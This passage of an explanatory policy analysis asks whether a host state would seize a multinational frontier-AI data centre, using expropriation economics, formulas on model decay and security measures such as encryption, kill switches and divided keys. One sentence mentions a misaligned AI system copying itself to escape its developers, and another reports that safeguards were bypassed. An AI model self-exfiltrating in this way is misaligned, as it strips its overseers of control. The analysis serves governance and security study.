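The last column is probably closer to what Arden could expect at first. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would probably run more slowly. Racks also generate fewer tokens in total when each user needs a fast response, and the R1 figures don't include the speed per user. Part of the site's power may go to cooling and other equipment that the benchmarks leave out. Arden's engineers would also be running the racks without NVIDIA's help.

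The mix of work also matters, because a copy that mostly reads long documents uses the chips differently from one that mostly writes. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates trends in AI, models inference in two stages, in which the chips first process the prompt and then generate the answer.

These copies are not the same as workers. Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" frontier companies could deploy by dividing the tokens their models process each day by the tokens a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. The result was 7 million, but it applies only to tasks that AI systems can already do. Arden's 5,000 copies could search a neighbour's software for weaknesses day and night, but adding more copies would not let them do work that the model is unable to do.

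Arden's racks might also become faster after the first day. Ibarra and colleagues found a wider gap between Vera Rubin and the GB200 when they used the GB200's performance in early 2025, which means that the older racks became faster after their introduction. Much of the software behind such gains is public, so Arden could keep downloading improvements after NVIDIA ended its support. But it would still need physical spare parts, and without them its chips would wear out much as Russia's seized airliners did.

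### What Arden could do with the model

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen frontier model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI on price, and if it stole an unreleased model, the developer could release its own best model and win the customers. Arden would have the chips, but its one site would compete with companies that have many, and foreign customers might fear lawsuits from the former partners.

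Arden could also sell the weights themselves to other governments without losing its own copy. Banerjee thinks that a state might pay more than $100 million, though he is not sure there is much of a market. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best ones, a buyer gains little from a stolen frontier model.

Removing the model's safety restrictions is a more plausible motive for a state. An attacker can train the model further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Arden would be well placed to do this because it would also have the chips and training code.

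Banerjee also mentions activists who believe in open models and might publish the weights, and a misaligned AI system that might copy itself to escape its developers. Neither is a reason for a host to seize a facility. He thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights because they would suffer diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. That concern doesn't apply to Arden, whose seizure is public, but publishing would give every rival what Arden had just taken. The exception he takes most seriously is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research (see "How fast a seized lead would shrink").

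### Training code, data and unpublished methods

Arden would need more than the weights to build the next model. According to Banerjee, weights reveal the architecture but not much else about how the developers made the model. But he adds that if the developers trained the model on their own internal documents, an attacker could ask it about their methods. A reader replied that current models probably have not learned these secrets. Arden might not need to ask the model, because some of the documents could be on the facility's servers.

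Copying the training code and data would also be quick. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes, and 10 terabytes would take a little over two hours to copy on the same 10-gigabit line. Using the code and data would take longer. Arden's engineers could probably adapt the seized model to a new task within weeks by training it further on a small set of examples. Building a successor would require a full training run, and chips used for training cannot serve users at the same time. A 100-megawatt site would have only a fiftieth of the 5 gigawatts of power that Belfield thought a leading run might need by 2030.

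Research methods are more valuable than weights in the long run but harder to use. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the companion to RAND's report on weights, stolen weights give an attacker "immediate, deployable capability", while stolen methods provide no model but can improve every model the attacker trains afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had learned this technique before it was published could have made any language model it trained much more useful.

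These methods include ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But a training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers to carry it out. Arden would have captured chips and data, so its main shortage would be engineers.

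How much of the method Arden already knows depends on how the partners organised the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts, some of whom thought even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call. They give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. If Arden's own engineers had worked in the facility for years, they would have picked up many such ideas before the seizure, much as Algerians learned to run the oil industry before 1971.

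The partners could prevent some of this through compartmentalisation, limiting each person to the part of the work they need to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this central to their recommendations. It would leave Arden with fragments of the work, but at the strictest levels it also restricts travel, communication and ordinary collaboration among researchers. Partners who wanted the project to move fast would be reluctant to go that far.

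### The staff

The technicians who run the power, cooling and network are likely to be local, so Arden could keep the building running. Fewer people know how to serve the model, and the foreign researchers would probably leave. If they worked remotely, as Hausenloy and colleagues thought possible, they would never have been in Arden.

Access to the weights may be limited to a very small group. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to jointly approve critical operations on the weights. If one of the two always comes from a partner country and works outside Arden, Arden's own staff cannot carry out those operations alone through the normal system. If both are in the building on the day of the seizure, Arden could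 try to force them to approve.

The staff are the strongest reason to doubt that Arden could do without its partners, but staff matter more for building a successor than for running the model Arden has just taken.

### RAND's security levels and the loss of the building

RAND's 2024 report grades the protection of weights by the kind of attacker it should stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs, including hackers who attack many targets at random.
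- SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy opportunities.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state cyber agencies, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Each level adds to the protections of the one below. RAND wants two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An SL5 developer would also keep weights on a completely isolated network unless they were in use to serve customers, and would supervise everyone with physical access to them. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force includes security staff from AI companies, want to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They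 plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Even SL5 is designed for attackers who have to get past the building's guards, but in Arden the guards work for the attacker. RAND includes "military takeover" in its list of 38 ways to steal weights, and cites Myanmar, where soldiers broke into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint. It expects such an attack to be enormously costly and provoke retaliation. But most of its analysis of states concerns foreign governments stealing in secret. It warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil.

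Encryption can still protect the weights after a developer loses the building, because only someone with the key can read the files. If Arden captures the disks but the key is in Corvia, Arden cannot use the model. But chips need readable weights while they run the model. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip. Many of RAND's experts recommended it as a next step towards protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

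The protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues found that some of it depended on a separate processor rather than the AI chip itself. Chip makers also did not design these features to withstand physical attacks, which is a serious limit when the attacker is a host with physical access to the hardware for as long as it likes.

The partners could also delete the weights. Deleting a short encryption key is quicker and makes every encrypted copy useless, including any that Arden has already moved. But this works only if Arden does not yet have a readable copy, and 27 minutes is not long for three governments to agree to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They would need to decide beforehand who may give the order, and keep a backup at home so that they lose little by giving it. They could also make the chips require regular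 permission from abroad, so that the model stops when the permission expires. Whoever gave that permission could also cut off Arden's legitimate use, a problem discussed in "Open seizure, secret copying and denying the model to partners".

Even if the partners deleted every file in time, Arden would keep the chips. It could download an open-weight model, probably weaker than the one it had tried to take, and have it running within days or weeks, judging by the experience with R1. To prevent this, the partners would need chips that run only approved code. Thiergart and colleagues want such chips for the systems that hold the weights, but they warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so AI developers have to ask for them while manufacturers are still designing the chips.

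## When seizure pays better than staying in the project

Arden could probably run the captured model, at least for a while. But seizing the facility would end the benefits of staying in the project, including Arden's share of the income, its use of the current model and every later model that Dunmark's researchers would have trained. Premise 3 is that the gain from seizure comes at once, and premise 4 is the conclusion that an AI facility therefore tempts its host more than an oil field does. Testing these premises requires measuring the gain and the loss on the same scale.

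### A deal that has to enforce itself

In Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994), as in the oil model of Guriev and colleagues, no court can hold the host to its promises. An investment deal therefore lasts only if the host always expects more from keeping it than from breaking it.

Thomas and Worrall's 1990 working paper, an earlier version under the same title, describes the deal as a game that repeats without end. In each period, the company decides how much to invest. Chance then determines whether the period is good or bad, and the project produces its output. The host can take an agreed payment *t* and leave the rest to the company, or it can keep the whole output *R*. If it keeps everything, the company never invests there again. Let *V* be the value, from the next period on, of everything the host can expect if it keeps the deal. The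 host will not seize the output as long as

$$t + \delta V \ge R$$

where δ is the discount factor. The future payments in *V* are what hold the host back. If both sides knew that a period was the last, *V* would be zero and the host "would certainly expropriate". The company would foresee this and not invest. The period before would then become the last one, and the same reasoning would apply to it, so a deal with a known end date unravels back to the beginning.

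Thomas and Worrall give an example in which good and bad years are equally likely. If the company invests 1, the efficient amount, a good year yields 4 and a bad year yields nothing. The project produces 2 a year on average, for a profit of 1. The most generous deal for the host gives it all of that profit. The company takes 2 in each good year, which covers its costs in good and bad years together, and the host keeps the other 2. In a good year the host can take 4 now, or 2 now and an average of 1 in every later year. The later payments are worth more than the extra 2 only if δ is above two-thirds. If the host is less patient, the company has to invest less so that there is less to take.

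When the company sets the terms, it does best by paying the host late. If δ is 7/8 in the same example, the company starts with about a quarter of the efficient investment. It raises investment to 43% of the efficient level after the first good year, 71% after the second and 100% after the third, and the host receives its first payment only in the third good year. The host has little to seize early on, and by the time the project is large, the payments are close enough to be worth waiting for.

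Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, showed that this pattern is very general. Whenever one side can break an agreement and the temptation to do so matters, every efficient agreement settles within a limited time into the arrangement that is best for that side. The host's share can therefore grow over the years, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, even if the host learns nothing.

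Partners in an AI project could copy this by building a small site in Arden first and enlarging both the site and Arden's share later. Imperial Oil did something similar in Canada. After cancelling its Cold Lake tar sands project in 1981, it resumed the project in six stages because, an executive said, it wanted to be sure the incentives were still there. Staging is probably harder for frontier AI, because a large training run needs most of its chips at the same time.

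### What changes when the host can run the project itself

Thomas and Worrall assume that the host cannot operate the project without the company. Seizure then yields one period's output and, in a version of the model with lasting equipment, the scrap value of the machines. A host with the weights, the chips and the serving software would get far more than scrap value.

Opp (2008) drops this assumption in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*. In his model, a government that takes over can run the project itself, but it earns only a fraction of the company's profit. Companies invest only if this fraction is low enough, so the host's lack of skill protects them. Opp's example is Bolivia, which announced in 2006 that it would take over the gas industry and then had to give up the plan because it lacked the expertise.

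Greater skill benefits the host only up to a point. At first, it makes the host's threat to take over more credible, so the host can demand a larger share of the profits. Beyond that point, seizure becomes so tempting that the company invests less, and both sides lose. If the host is skilled enough, the company doesn't invest at all, and the host has to run the project with its own inferior methods.

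An AI facility is unusual because Arden's skill matters little on the first day after a seizure, when it has the same model as its partners, running on the same chips. Its disadvantage appears later, when the partners have a better model. The formulas below illustrate this with invented numbers. They are this reference's own and are simpler than Thomas and Worrall's model or Opp's.

### An oil field at a fraction of its output

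Let *v* be what an up-to-date project is worth per quarter to everyone in it, and *s* the share that goes to the host. If Arden stays, it gets *sv* this quarter. It will get the same next quarter, but it values that at only δ*sv* today, then δ²*sv* for the quarter after that, and so on. The whole series adds up to

$$\text{staying} = \frac{s\,v}{1-\delta}$$

With δ = 0.97, a year's delay reduces the value of a payment by about 11%, and the series is worth 33 times one quarter's payment. A 20% share is then worth about 6.7*v*.

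Suppose the project is an oil field, and Arden can produce only a fraction *e* of the former output after seizing it. Arden would keep all of that output, so seizure is worth *ev*/(1−δ). Arden does better by staying if its share *s* is larger than *e*. For example, a host that could run the field at half its former output gains more by staying if it receives 60% of the value, and more by seizing the field if it receives 40%.

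Patience makes no difference here, because δ affects both sides equally. A seized field brings in income over the same years as one the company runs. Patience does matter in the models of Thomas and Worrall and of Guriev and colleagues, because the host can also take oil that is ready for sale. But that oil is at most one period's output, and after selling it, the host still depends on income from the field.

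### A frozen model

A seized model starts at full value. Arden keeps all of *v* in the first quarter, and then the model falls behind. The decay factor λ is the share of its value that is left after each further quarter, so the model is worth λ*v* in the second quarter, λ²*v* in the third and so on. Adding these up with the discount factor gives

$$\text{seizing} = \frac{v}{1-\delta\lambda}$$

and Arden does better by staying if

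$$s > \frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta\lambda}$$

The table gives the smallest share that keeps Arden in the project. With λ = 0.6, the model loses half its value in about four months, and with λ = 0.84, that takes a year. The section "How fast a seized lead would shrink" covers the evidence for such numbers.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.84 | λ = 1 (no decay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient host (δ = 0.97) | 7% | 16% | 100% |
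| Impatient host (δ = 0.7) | 52% | 73% | 100% |

An oil host stays if *s* exceeds *e*, the fraction of its former output that the field would produce after a seizure, so the figures for models can be converted into equivalent oil fields. For a patient host, a frozen model that keeps 60% of its value each quarter (λ = 0.6) is as tempting as an oil field that would produce only 7% of its former output after the seizure. That is close to Iran's position during the boycott. Productivity losses in countries that expropriated foreign oil companies suggest that *e* is very roughly between 0.4 and 0.7, which would make an oil field much more tempting to a patient host than the frozen model. To be as tempting as a field run at half its former output, the model would have to keep about 97% of its value each quarter.

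Premise 4 therefore does not follow from premise 3. Seizure does bring larger gains at first. With δ = 0.97 and λ = 0.6, Arden receives about 2.1*v* in the first year after a seizure, against less than 0.8*v* from a 20% share in the project. But by then it has received almost nine-tenths of the seized model's total value. The cumulative value of the 20% share overtakes that of the seized model in the fifteenth quarter after the seizure. In the long run, the share is worth 6.7*v* and the seized model 2.4*v*.

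A government that doesn't expect to be in power in four years needs a larger share of the project's value to stay. A δ of 0.7 per quarter corresponds to a government that thinks it has about a one-in-four chance of still being in power a year later. That government needs 52% of the value to stay even if the model loses value quickly, and few hosts other than a dominant member could expect that much.

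Slow decay also favours seizure. Thomas and Worrall found that a patient enough host can be trusted with an efficient amount of equipment, provided there is an upper limit to what seizure is worth. When λ is below 1, the seized model is worth at most *v*/(1−λ), or 2.5*v* at λ = 0.6, however patient Arden is, while the value of staying keeps growing with Arden's patience. If the model never lost any value (λ = 1), Arden would have to receive everything to be willing to stay, and extra patience would not help because the value of seizure would grow along with the value of staying.

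Companies in other industries already rely on decay to discourage expropriation. Thomas and Worrall list a constant flow of innovations among the methods companies use, along with putting parts of an operation in different countries and choosing technology that is hard to run without outside help. A joint AI project that regularly trains new models gets the first of these protections as a by-product. If it stopped training, for example because of a safety agreement, λ would rise and the host would be more tempted to seize the last model.

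### One-off gains and penalties

The formula treats the seized model as a source of income, but a state might want it for a single use, such as breaking into a rival's military networks before the rival can repair them. Let *S* be the value of that one-time gain, counting only uses that the project would have refused. If the partners let Arden search for weaknesses in its own software, that use doesn't count toward *S*, because Arden can do it without seizing the facility.

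Let *P* be the total penalty for seizing the facility, such as lost trade or retaliation ("Open seizure, secret copying and denying the model to partners" discusses where it would come from). Seizure then pays if

$$\frac{v}{1-\delta\lambda} + S - P > \frac{s\,v}{1-\delta}$$

With *s* = 0.2, δ = 0.97 and λ = 0.6, the one-off gain minus the penalty, *S* − *P*, has to exceed about 4.3*v*, which is more than a year of the project's value to all its members. If the model decays more slowly, at λ = 0.84, a net gain of 1.3*v* is enough. An impatient host with δ = 0.7 needs no one-off gain, because at λ = 0.6 the seized model is already worth about 1.1*v* more than staying. Only a penalty that exceeds *S* by at least that much would deter Arden.

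How large *S* could be depends mostly on whether the first state to use a powerful model gains a lasting advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could enforce agreements about their own use, includes a simple model of two states that can race to develop AI, or agree not to race and perhaps defect later. In the model, an agreement is less stable the more it lets the first defector raise its chance of winning. In those terms, *S* is the increase in that chance multiplied by the value of winning. If Arden thought winning was worth 100*v*, a seizure that raised its chance by five percentage points would make *S* 5*v*. That is just enough to exceed 4.3*v*, provided *P* is less than 0.7*v*.

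Estimates of the value of winning therefore matter a great deal. Someone who thinks the first state with AGI will dominate the others can put *S* at hundreds of times *v*, and then no realistic share will keep Arden in the project. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy like electricity would put *S* close to zero, apart from short-lived military uses. People who argue that seizure is tempting because weights can be copied often assume a high *S* without saying so.

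The same paper describes a gain from staying that is easy to leave out of *s*. If the agreement makes a catastrophe less likely, a state that breaks it gives up some of its own safety. Seizure might restart a race between Arden and its former partners, which would expose Arden to the risks too.

The penalties for seizing a facility may grow more slowly than its value. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Denying the Temptation to GRAB*, a study of natural resource investment, divide the costs of expropriation into lower efficiency, a damaged reputation and compensation to the owner. They expect the chance of expropriation to rise with a project's profits, because the government's gain grows faster than these costs. Investors who see a government take $200 million are more alarmed than if it had taken $100 million, but not twice as alarmed. If a new model were ten times as valuable as the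 last, seizing it would probably do less than ten times as much damage to Arden's reputation.

A fixed penalty can also encourage a host to take more. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka, which had nationalised petrol distribution facilities belonging to American oil companies. The Sri Lankan government then nationalised almost all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost its aid. Likewise, if the partners would impose the full penalty for seizing the chips alone, Arden might as well take the weights and the code too.

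### Large hosts and small hosts

MacAskill's plan for Forethought gives a rough idea of *s* in practice. Each of the eight smaller founders would hold just under 2% of the equity on average. If they split their half of the computing power equally, each would host about 6% of the total.

A host that seizes only 6% of the chips can run far fewer copies of the model, even if it has the complete weights. If the value of the seized model is proportional to the number of chips, the share needed to keep this host in the project is also 6% of the figure in the table. For a patient small host, that is about 0.4% with quick decay and 1% with slow decay, so an equity share of nearly 2% is enough. For an impatient one, it is about 3% with quick decay and 5% with slow decay, so the same equity share is too small. Spreading the data centres over several countries therefore makes seizure less attractive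 as well as harder, but only for hosts that don't have many chips of their own.

The same reasoning gives the United States, which would host half the chips, thresholds between 4% and 36%, all below its 52% of the equity. On these assumptions, it has no reason to seize the facility for the income alone. But the takeover MacAskill warns of would come after the project had created AGI, when *S* would be very large and American companies could run the weights on many chips outside the project. The eight hosts with small shares could therefore have quite different reasons from the United States for seizing the same model.

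Equity is only a rough measure of *s*. Hosts also receive electricity payments, jobs, taxes and access to the model, which add to the value of staying. But founders would have to invest in proportion to their equity, and a host that seizes the facility stops paying. The relevant benefit is therefore what remains after subtracting Arden's future contributions.

### When the temptation is strongest

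The best time to seize a model is soon after its training ends, because Arden's partners have just paid for the run and the model has not yet started to fall behind. If λ is 0.84 and Arden waits nine months while the project trains the next model, the existing one loses about 40% of its value. Arden also has little reason to act shortly before a run finishes, because it could get a better model by waiting a few weeks.

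Thomas and Worrall found the same pattern in ordinary investment. The host is most tempted to seize the investment when output is high, and the company has to promise it more afterwards to keep the deal. Partners in an AI project could raise Arden's share after every successful training run. They would have to agree on this before the run, because Arden would have more bargaining power once its soldiers surrounded a valuable new model.

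Large jumps in capability also increase the expected loss from seizure. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser show that investors lose more to expropriation if profits vary, even if the average profit and the average chance of seizure stay the same. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, and the host has a 10% chance of seizing it in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. The expected loss is 25, compared with 20 for a project that is always worth 100 and has a 20% chance of seizure. Companies therefore have a reason to choose safer projects with lower profits. An AI project might release frequent, modest improvements for the same reason, or keep its most capable model away from the host.

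Arden may also be tempted to seize the facility when the project seems about to fail, for example because its partners are quarrelling and might leave. Suppose Arden is patient (δ = 0.97) but thinks there is a 28% chance each quarter that the project will collapse and leave it with nothing. That reduces its effective discount factor for staying to about 0.7. Arden still discounts the value of a seized model at δ = 0.97, because the model would survive the project's collapse. It would now need a 72% share to stay if λ is 0.6, and more than 100% if λ is 0.84, so in the second case no share would be enough.

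These thresholds are higher than the 52% and 73% in the table, where the host's impatience applies to both options. A government that fears losing power cares less about all later benefits, including those from the seized model, while one that fears the end of the project cares less only about the benefits of staying. Partners can reduce Arden's benefits from staying by preparing for a seizure, for example by removing equipment or moving their next training run elsewhere. Oil companies did something similar in Venezuela when they cut exploration before the handover.

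A fixed deadline might have a similar effect. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would replace the interim arrangement within five years of creating AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The project could continue under new terms, so this deadline differs from the known final period in Thomas and Worrall's model. But a host that expects worse terms has a reason to seize the facility before the negotiations, and the deadline comes when the AI model is likely to be most valuable.

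The evidence on whether political instability leads to expropriation is mixed. In Opp's model, a government that suddenly becomes less patient, for example after a change of regime, may expropriate a company it previously left alone. Opp cites a study by Li that found more expropriations where governments changed often, and Guriev and colleagues also found that a new leader raised the risk. Minor repeated an earlier study of the link, found reasons to doubt it, and suggested economic performance as an alternative explanation. Cole and English (1992), in *Direct Investment*, also connect seizure with bad economic times. This is compatible with seizure being more tempting when output is high, because a government can badly need money while a foreign project is doing well.

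### What the formulas leave out

The project's value probably won't stay constant. If *v* grew by 2% each quarter while the frozen model decayed as before, staying would be worth nearly three times as much at δ = 0.97. The share needed to keep Arden in the project would fall from 7% to about 2.5% at λ = 0.6. Fast progress makes staying more attractive because it raises the project's value and makes the frozen model obsolete sooner. But this holds only if Arden believes its partners will still give it access to the better models.

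The formulas also leave out the captured chips, which Arden could use to run newer open-weight models. Suppose this gave Arden at least 10% of *v* every quarter, however old the seized model became. At δ = 0.97 and λ = 0.6, seizure would then be worth 5.5*v* instead of 2.4*v*, and the share needed to keep Arden in the project would rise from 7% to about 16%. This overstates Arden's gain over a long period because the chips would wear out. Still, the building's small but lasting benefit can be worth more to a patient host than the short-lived lead from the weights.

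Arden's partners might also return after a seizure. Thomas and Worrall point out that a threat never to invest again is not entirely believable, because both sides would gain from resuming the deal. In one of their examples, with efficient investment and no uncertainty, δ has to be at least 0.5 if the company can commit to staying away for ever, but about 0.71 if the two sides can renegotiate. Host states in the 1970s often hired foreign oil companies again as contractors. If Arden expects Belmar to sell it chips and Dunmark to sell it updates after a few angry years, it may not expect its model to stay frozen.

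A state's decision also depends on the interests of its leaders and officials. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser include the political benefits of expropriation, which can be large even if the country loses money. Mexico still celebrates the anniversary of its seizure of foreign oil facilities on 18 March 1938. They also mention officials who encourage popular anger because they want to control the resources. A general who would control the model after a seizure might favor one, since most of the income from staying in the AI project may go to the treasury.

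Bostrom argues in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* that wide shareholding would give powerful individuals inside the host country a personal interest in protecting the company's property. If Arden's ministers, pension funds and business owners all held shares, those who gained from a seizure would face domestic opponents who lost from it. This could make seizure less attractive even without foreign sanctions. Wide shareholding would help least against a leader who wants the model in order to stay in power, because he could use the model against the shareholders too.

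## Open seizure, secret copying and denying the model to partners

So far Arden has had two choices, staying in the project or seizing it. Copyable weights give it a third, which is to copy the files in secret and remain a member. An oil host cannot do this, because any oil it siphons off is missing from someone else's supply.

But copying the model doesn't deprive anyone of it, and if Corvia has a backup and enough chips to run it, a seizure merely brings Arden level with Corvia. Suppose Arden wants to use the model to break into Corvia's networks. Corvia can use its own copy to find and repair the same weaknesses, so the one-off gain *S* may be small.

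### Copying, seizure and denial compared

| | Secret copying | Open seizure, partners keep a copy | Seizure with denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Arden gains | The weights, to run on its own chips, and perhaps every later model too | The weights, the chips and the code, and freedom from the project's rules; Arden is level with its partners | The same, plus a lead until the partners rebuild |
| What it costs | Little, unless the partners find out | Its share of the project, new chips, later models and whatever retaliation follows | The same, with angrier partners who have less left to protect |
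| Whether the partners notice | Perhaps never, or years later | Within hours | Within minutes, when their access stops |

Nobody knows how likely a host is to be caught copying. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is weak evidence of how often it happens, because copying leaves the original in place. Logs may not help much either. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), even if nobody can tamper with the logs, an attacker might extract weights through side channels, which are physical signals such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for whoever runs the hardware than for an outsider. Arden is probably more likely to give itself away by using the copy, for example in a series of cyberattacks that only the project's model could have carried out.

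To deny the model to its partners, Arden has to control every copy. Developers train a frontier model on many machines, each holding the weights, and save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) along the way. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, so Arden can't be sure that its partners have no copy. If Arden later gave the building back, the partners couldn't be sure that it hadn't kept a copy of its own.

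### Denial without seizure

A government can deny a model to its allies without sending soldiers. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce wrote to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies in allied countries lost access in the middle of their work and usually had no claim under their contracts. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

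The US government took nothing from Anthropic and apparently acted for safety reasons, because someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. But the effect on allies was the same as if a host state had cut off their access. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an older example of both secret copying and denial to partners, though no state seized a laboratory. Britain and Canada contributed research and some of their scientists. Belfield notes that after the war the United States shut them out of decisions and denied them access to the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, had passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. He confessed in January 1950, five months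 after the first Soviet test.

Partners who fear being denied a service tend to build alternatives. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that Europe, Russia and China then spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own satellite systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou). Members of a joint AI project would probably respond similarly by keeping backups and chips at home, and each backup would make a later seizure less useful to the host.

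### The case for copying in secret

If Arden can copy the weights without anyone noticing, it has little reason to seize the building. This may be the most serious objection to the whole argument, because copyable weights could be tempting and still lead to theft rather than takeover.

The formulas for staying and seizing can be extended to test it. Let *c* be how much work Arden's own chips can do with the copy, as a fraction of what the whole facility can do. Let *q* be the chance that the partners find out, in which case they expel Arden at once but cannot get the copy back. Then

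$$\text{copying} = \frac{c\,v}{1-\delta\lambda} + (1-q)\,\frac{s\,v}{1-\delta}$$

Suppose the patient host from before, with δ = 0.97, λ = 0.6 and a 20% share, has chips of its own that can do a tenth of the facility's work. The copy is then worth about 0.24*v*, the share 6.7*v* and seizure 2.4*v*. Copying therefore beats seizure unless the chance of discovery exceeds about two-thirds.

Copying must also be better for Arden than honest membership, which is a harder test. Arden risks a share worth 6.7*v* for a copy worth 0.24*v*, so copying once is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 4%. Copying every new model would keep Arden's copy current and give it a tenth of *v* every quarter. That is worth 3.3*v*, more than the entire seized facility with its frozen model, though each copy is another chance to be caught. If Arden wants the model for a single operation, a secret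 copy may deliver *S* without the penalty *P* for a seizure. Secrecy therefore becomes more attractive the more Arden's temptation depends on such one-off uses.

An impatient host calculates differently. With δ = 0.7, seizure is worth 1.7*v* and copying at most 0.84*v*, even if nobody ever finds out.

### What a copy does not give the host

A copy of the weights comes without chips. This matters most to a small host that has few of its own, for which *c* may be close to zero. The chips are a fixed asset, like a refinery, and can't be copied. Arden might seize the facility for its chips, but that wouldn't show that copyable weights make the facility more tempting than an oil field.

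In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, any four founders can block certain decisions, including what goals the developers give the model and when to deploy it. Arden could escape these vetoes by running a secret copy, but only for work that it can hide. It could plan a cyberattack, but it could hardly equip its whole civil service or sell access abroad without its partners asking where the model came from. Seizing the facility would let it do these things openly. It would also end the partners' power to switch off Arden's access, a power that a host might fear after June 2026 even if it had no aggressive plans.

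Arden can gain exclusive possession of the model only by seizing the facility and denying its partners the model. This argument works best for a project like MAGIC, whose single site would hold the only frontier model. It is weak where partners keep backups or where companies outside the project have models almost as good.

Open seizure is therefore most plausible when the host is short of chips or time, or when the facility holds the only copy of the weights. A patient host with its own data centres has better reasons to copy the weights secretly than to seize the facility, if it breaks the deal at all.

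### When every member already has the weights

In one version of Belfield's plan, the project sends the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. If Arden is a member, seizing the facility gives it neither a new model nor a lead over anyone else. It does gain the chips on its soil and the freedom to ignore the licence.

Belfield wants inspectors to stop the licensed users from copying the weights or training the model further in ways that give it dangerous abilities. He bases this on the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of uranium fuel, but copying is harder to detect than missing uranium. Inspectors can find a shortfall by weighing the uranium, whereas copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so checking the file won't reveal that someone copied it.

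Better hardware might solve part of this. If the weights never left approved chips in readable form, inspectors could check the chips. *AI Security Priorities* mentions keeping weights on chips this way as a possible basis for international verification of who uses a model and how. Until the hardware works, a project that sends out weights has to assume that some members will make extra copies.

Keeping the weights in one place and giving members only network access doesn't fully prevent copying either. Someone with enough access can clone the model without stealing any files by training another model to imitate its answers. Researchers who study the model may also learn how to build something similar. The project could limit what each group sees. For example, testers can look for dangerous abilities over a network. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but they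 can often use those of an older model.

Sending the weights to every member thus protects the partners from being denied the model and removes most of the reason to seize the weights. It also gives an outside state more places from which to steal them.

### The United States as the likely seizer

Arden is a small host, but MacAskill worries about a takeover by the United States, which would host half of the project's computing power and have many other chips.

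He proposes two safeguards against this. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed.

The standard cryptographic method for this kind of rule is secret sharing, which hides the key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point on the same curve. With a suitable type of curve, six points are enough to find the curve and the key, while five fit every possible key and so reveal nothing. The United States could not read the weights alone. The other founders could read them without the United States if they had stored the encrypted files at home, and could run the model on the half of the chips outside American territory. On paper this works well,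 because only the defector loses the model.

The divided key mainly protects stored files, because chips need readable weights to run the model. Once six founders have agreed to deploy the model in American data centres, its protection depends on hardware that the defector controls.

In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Bostrom describes a kill switch that no single country could use alone to stop the project. Each country in a group would regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep working as long as enough messages arrived. If the data centres needed messages from three of the eight smaller founders, any six of those founders could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but five could not.

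If the countries send the messages weekly, the United States could run the seized data centres for up to a week, but if they send them every few minutes, a broken cable could stop the project. Even an instant switch stops only the project's own chips, and someone could copy a terabyte or two of weights to other data centres in under half an hour. The switch therefore works best against a small host with nowhere else to run the model, but MacAskill wants it for the United States, which has more alternatives than any other member.

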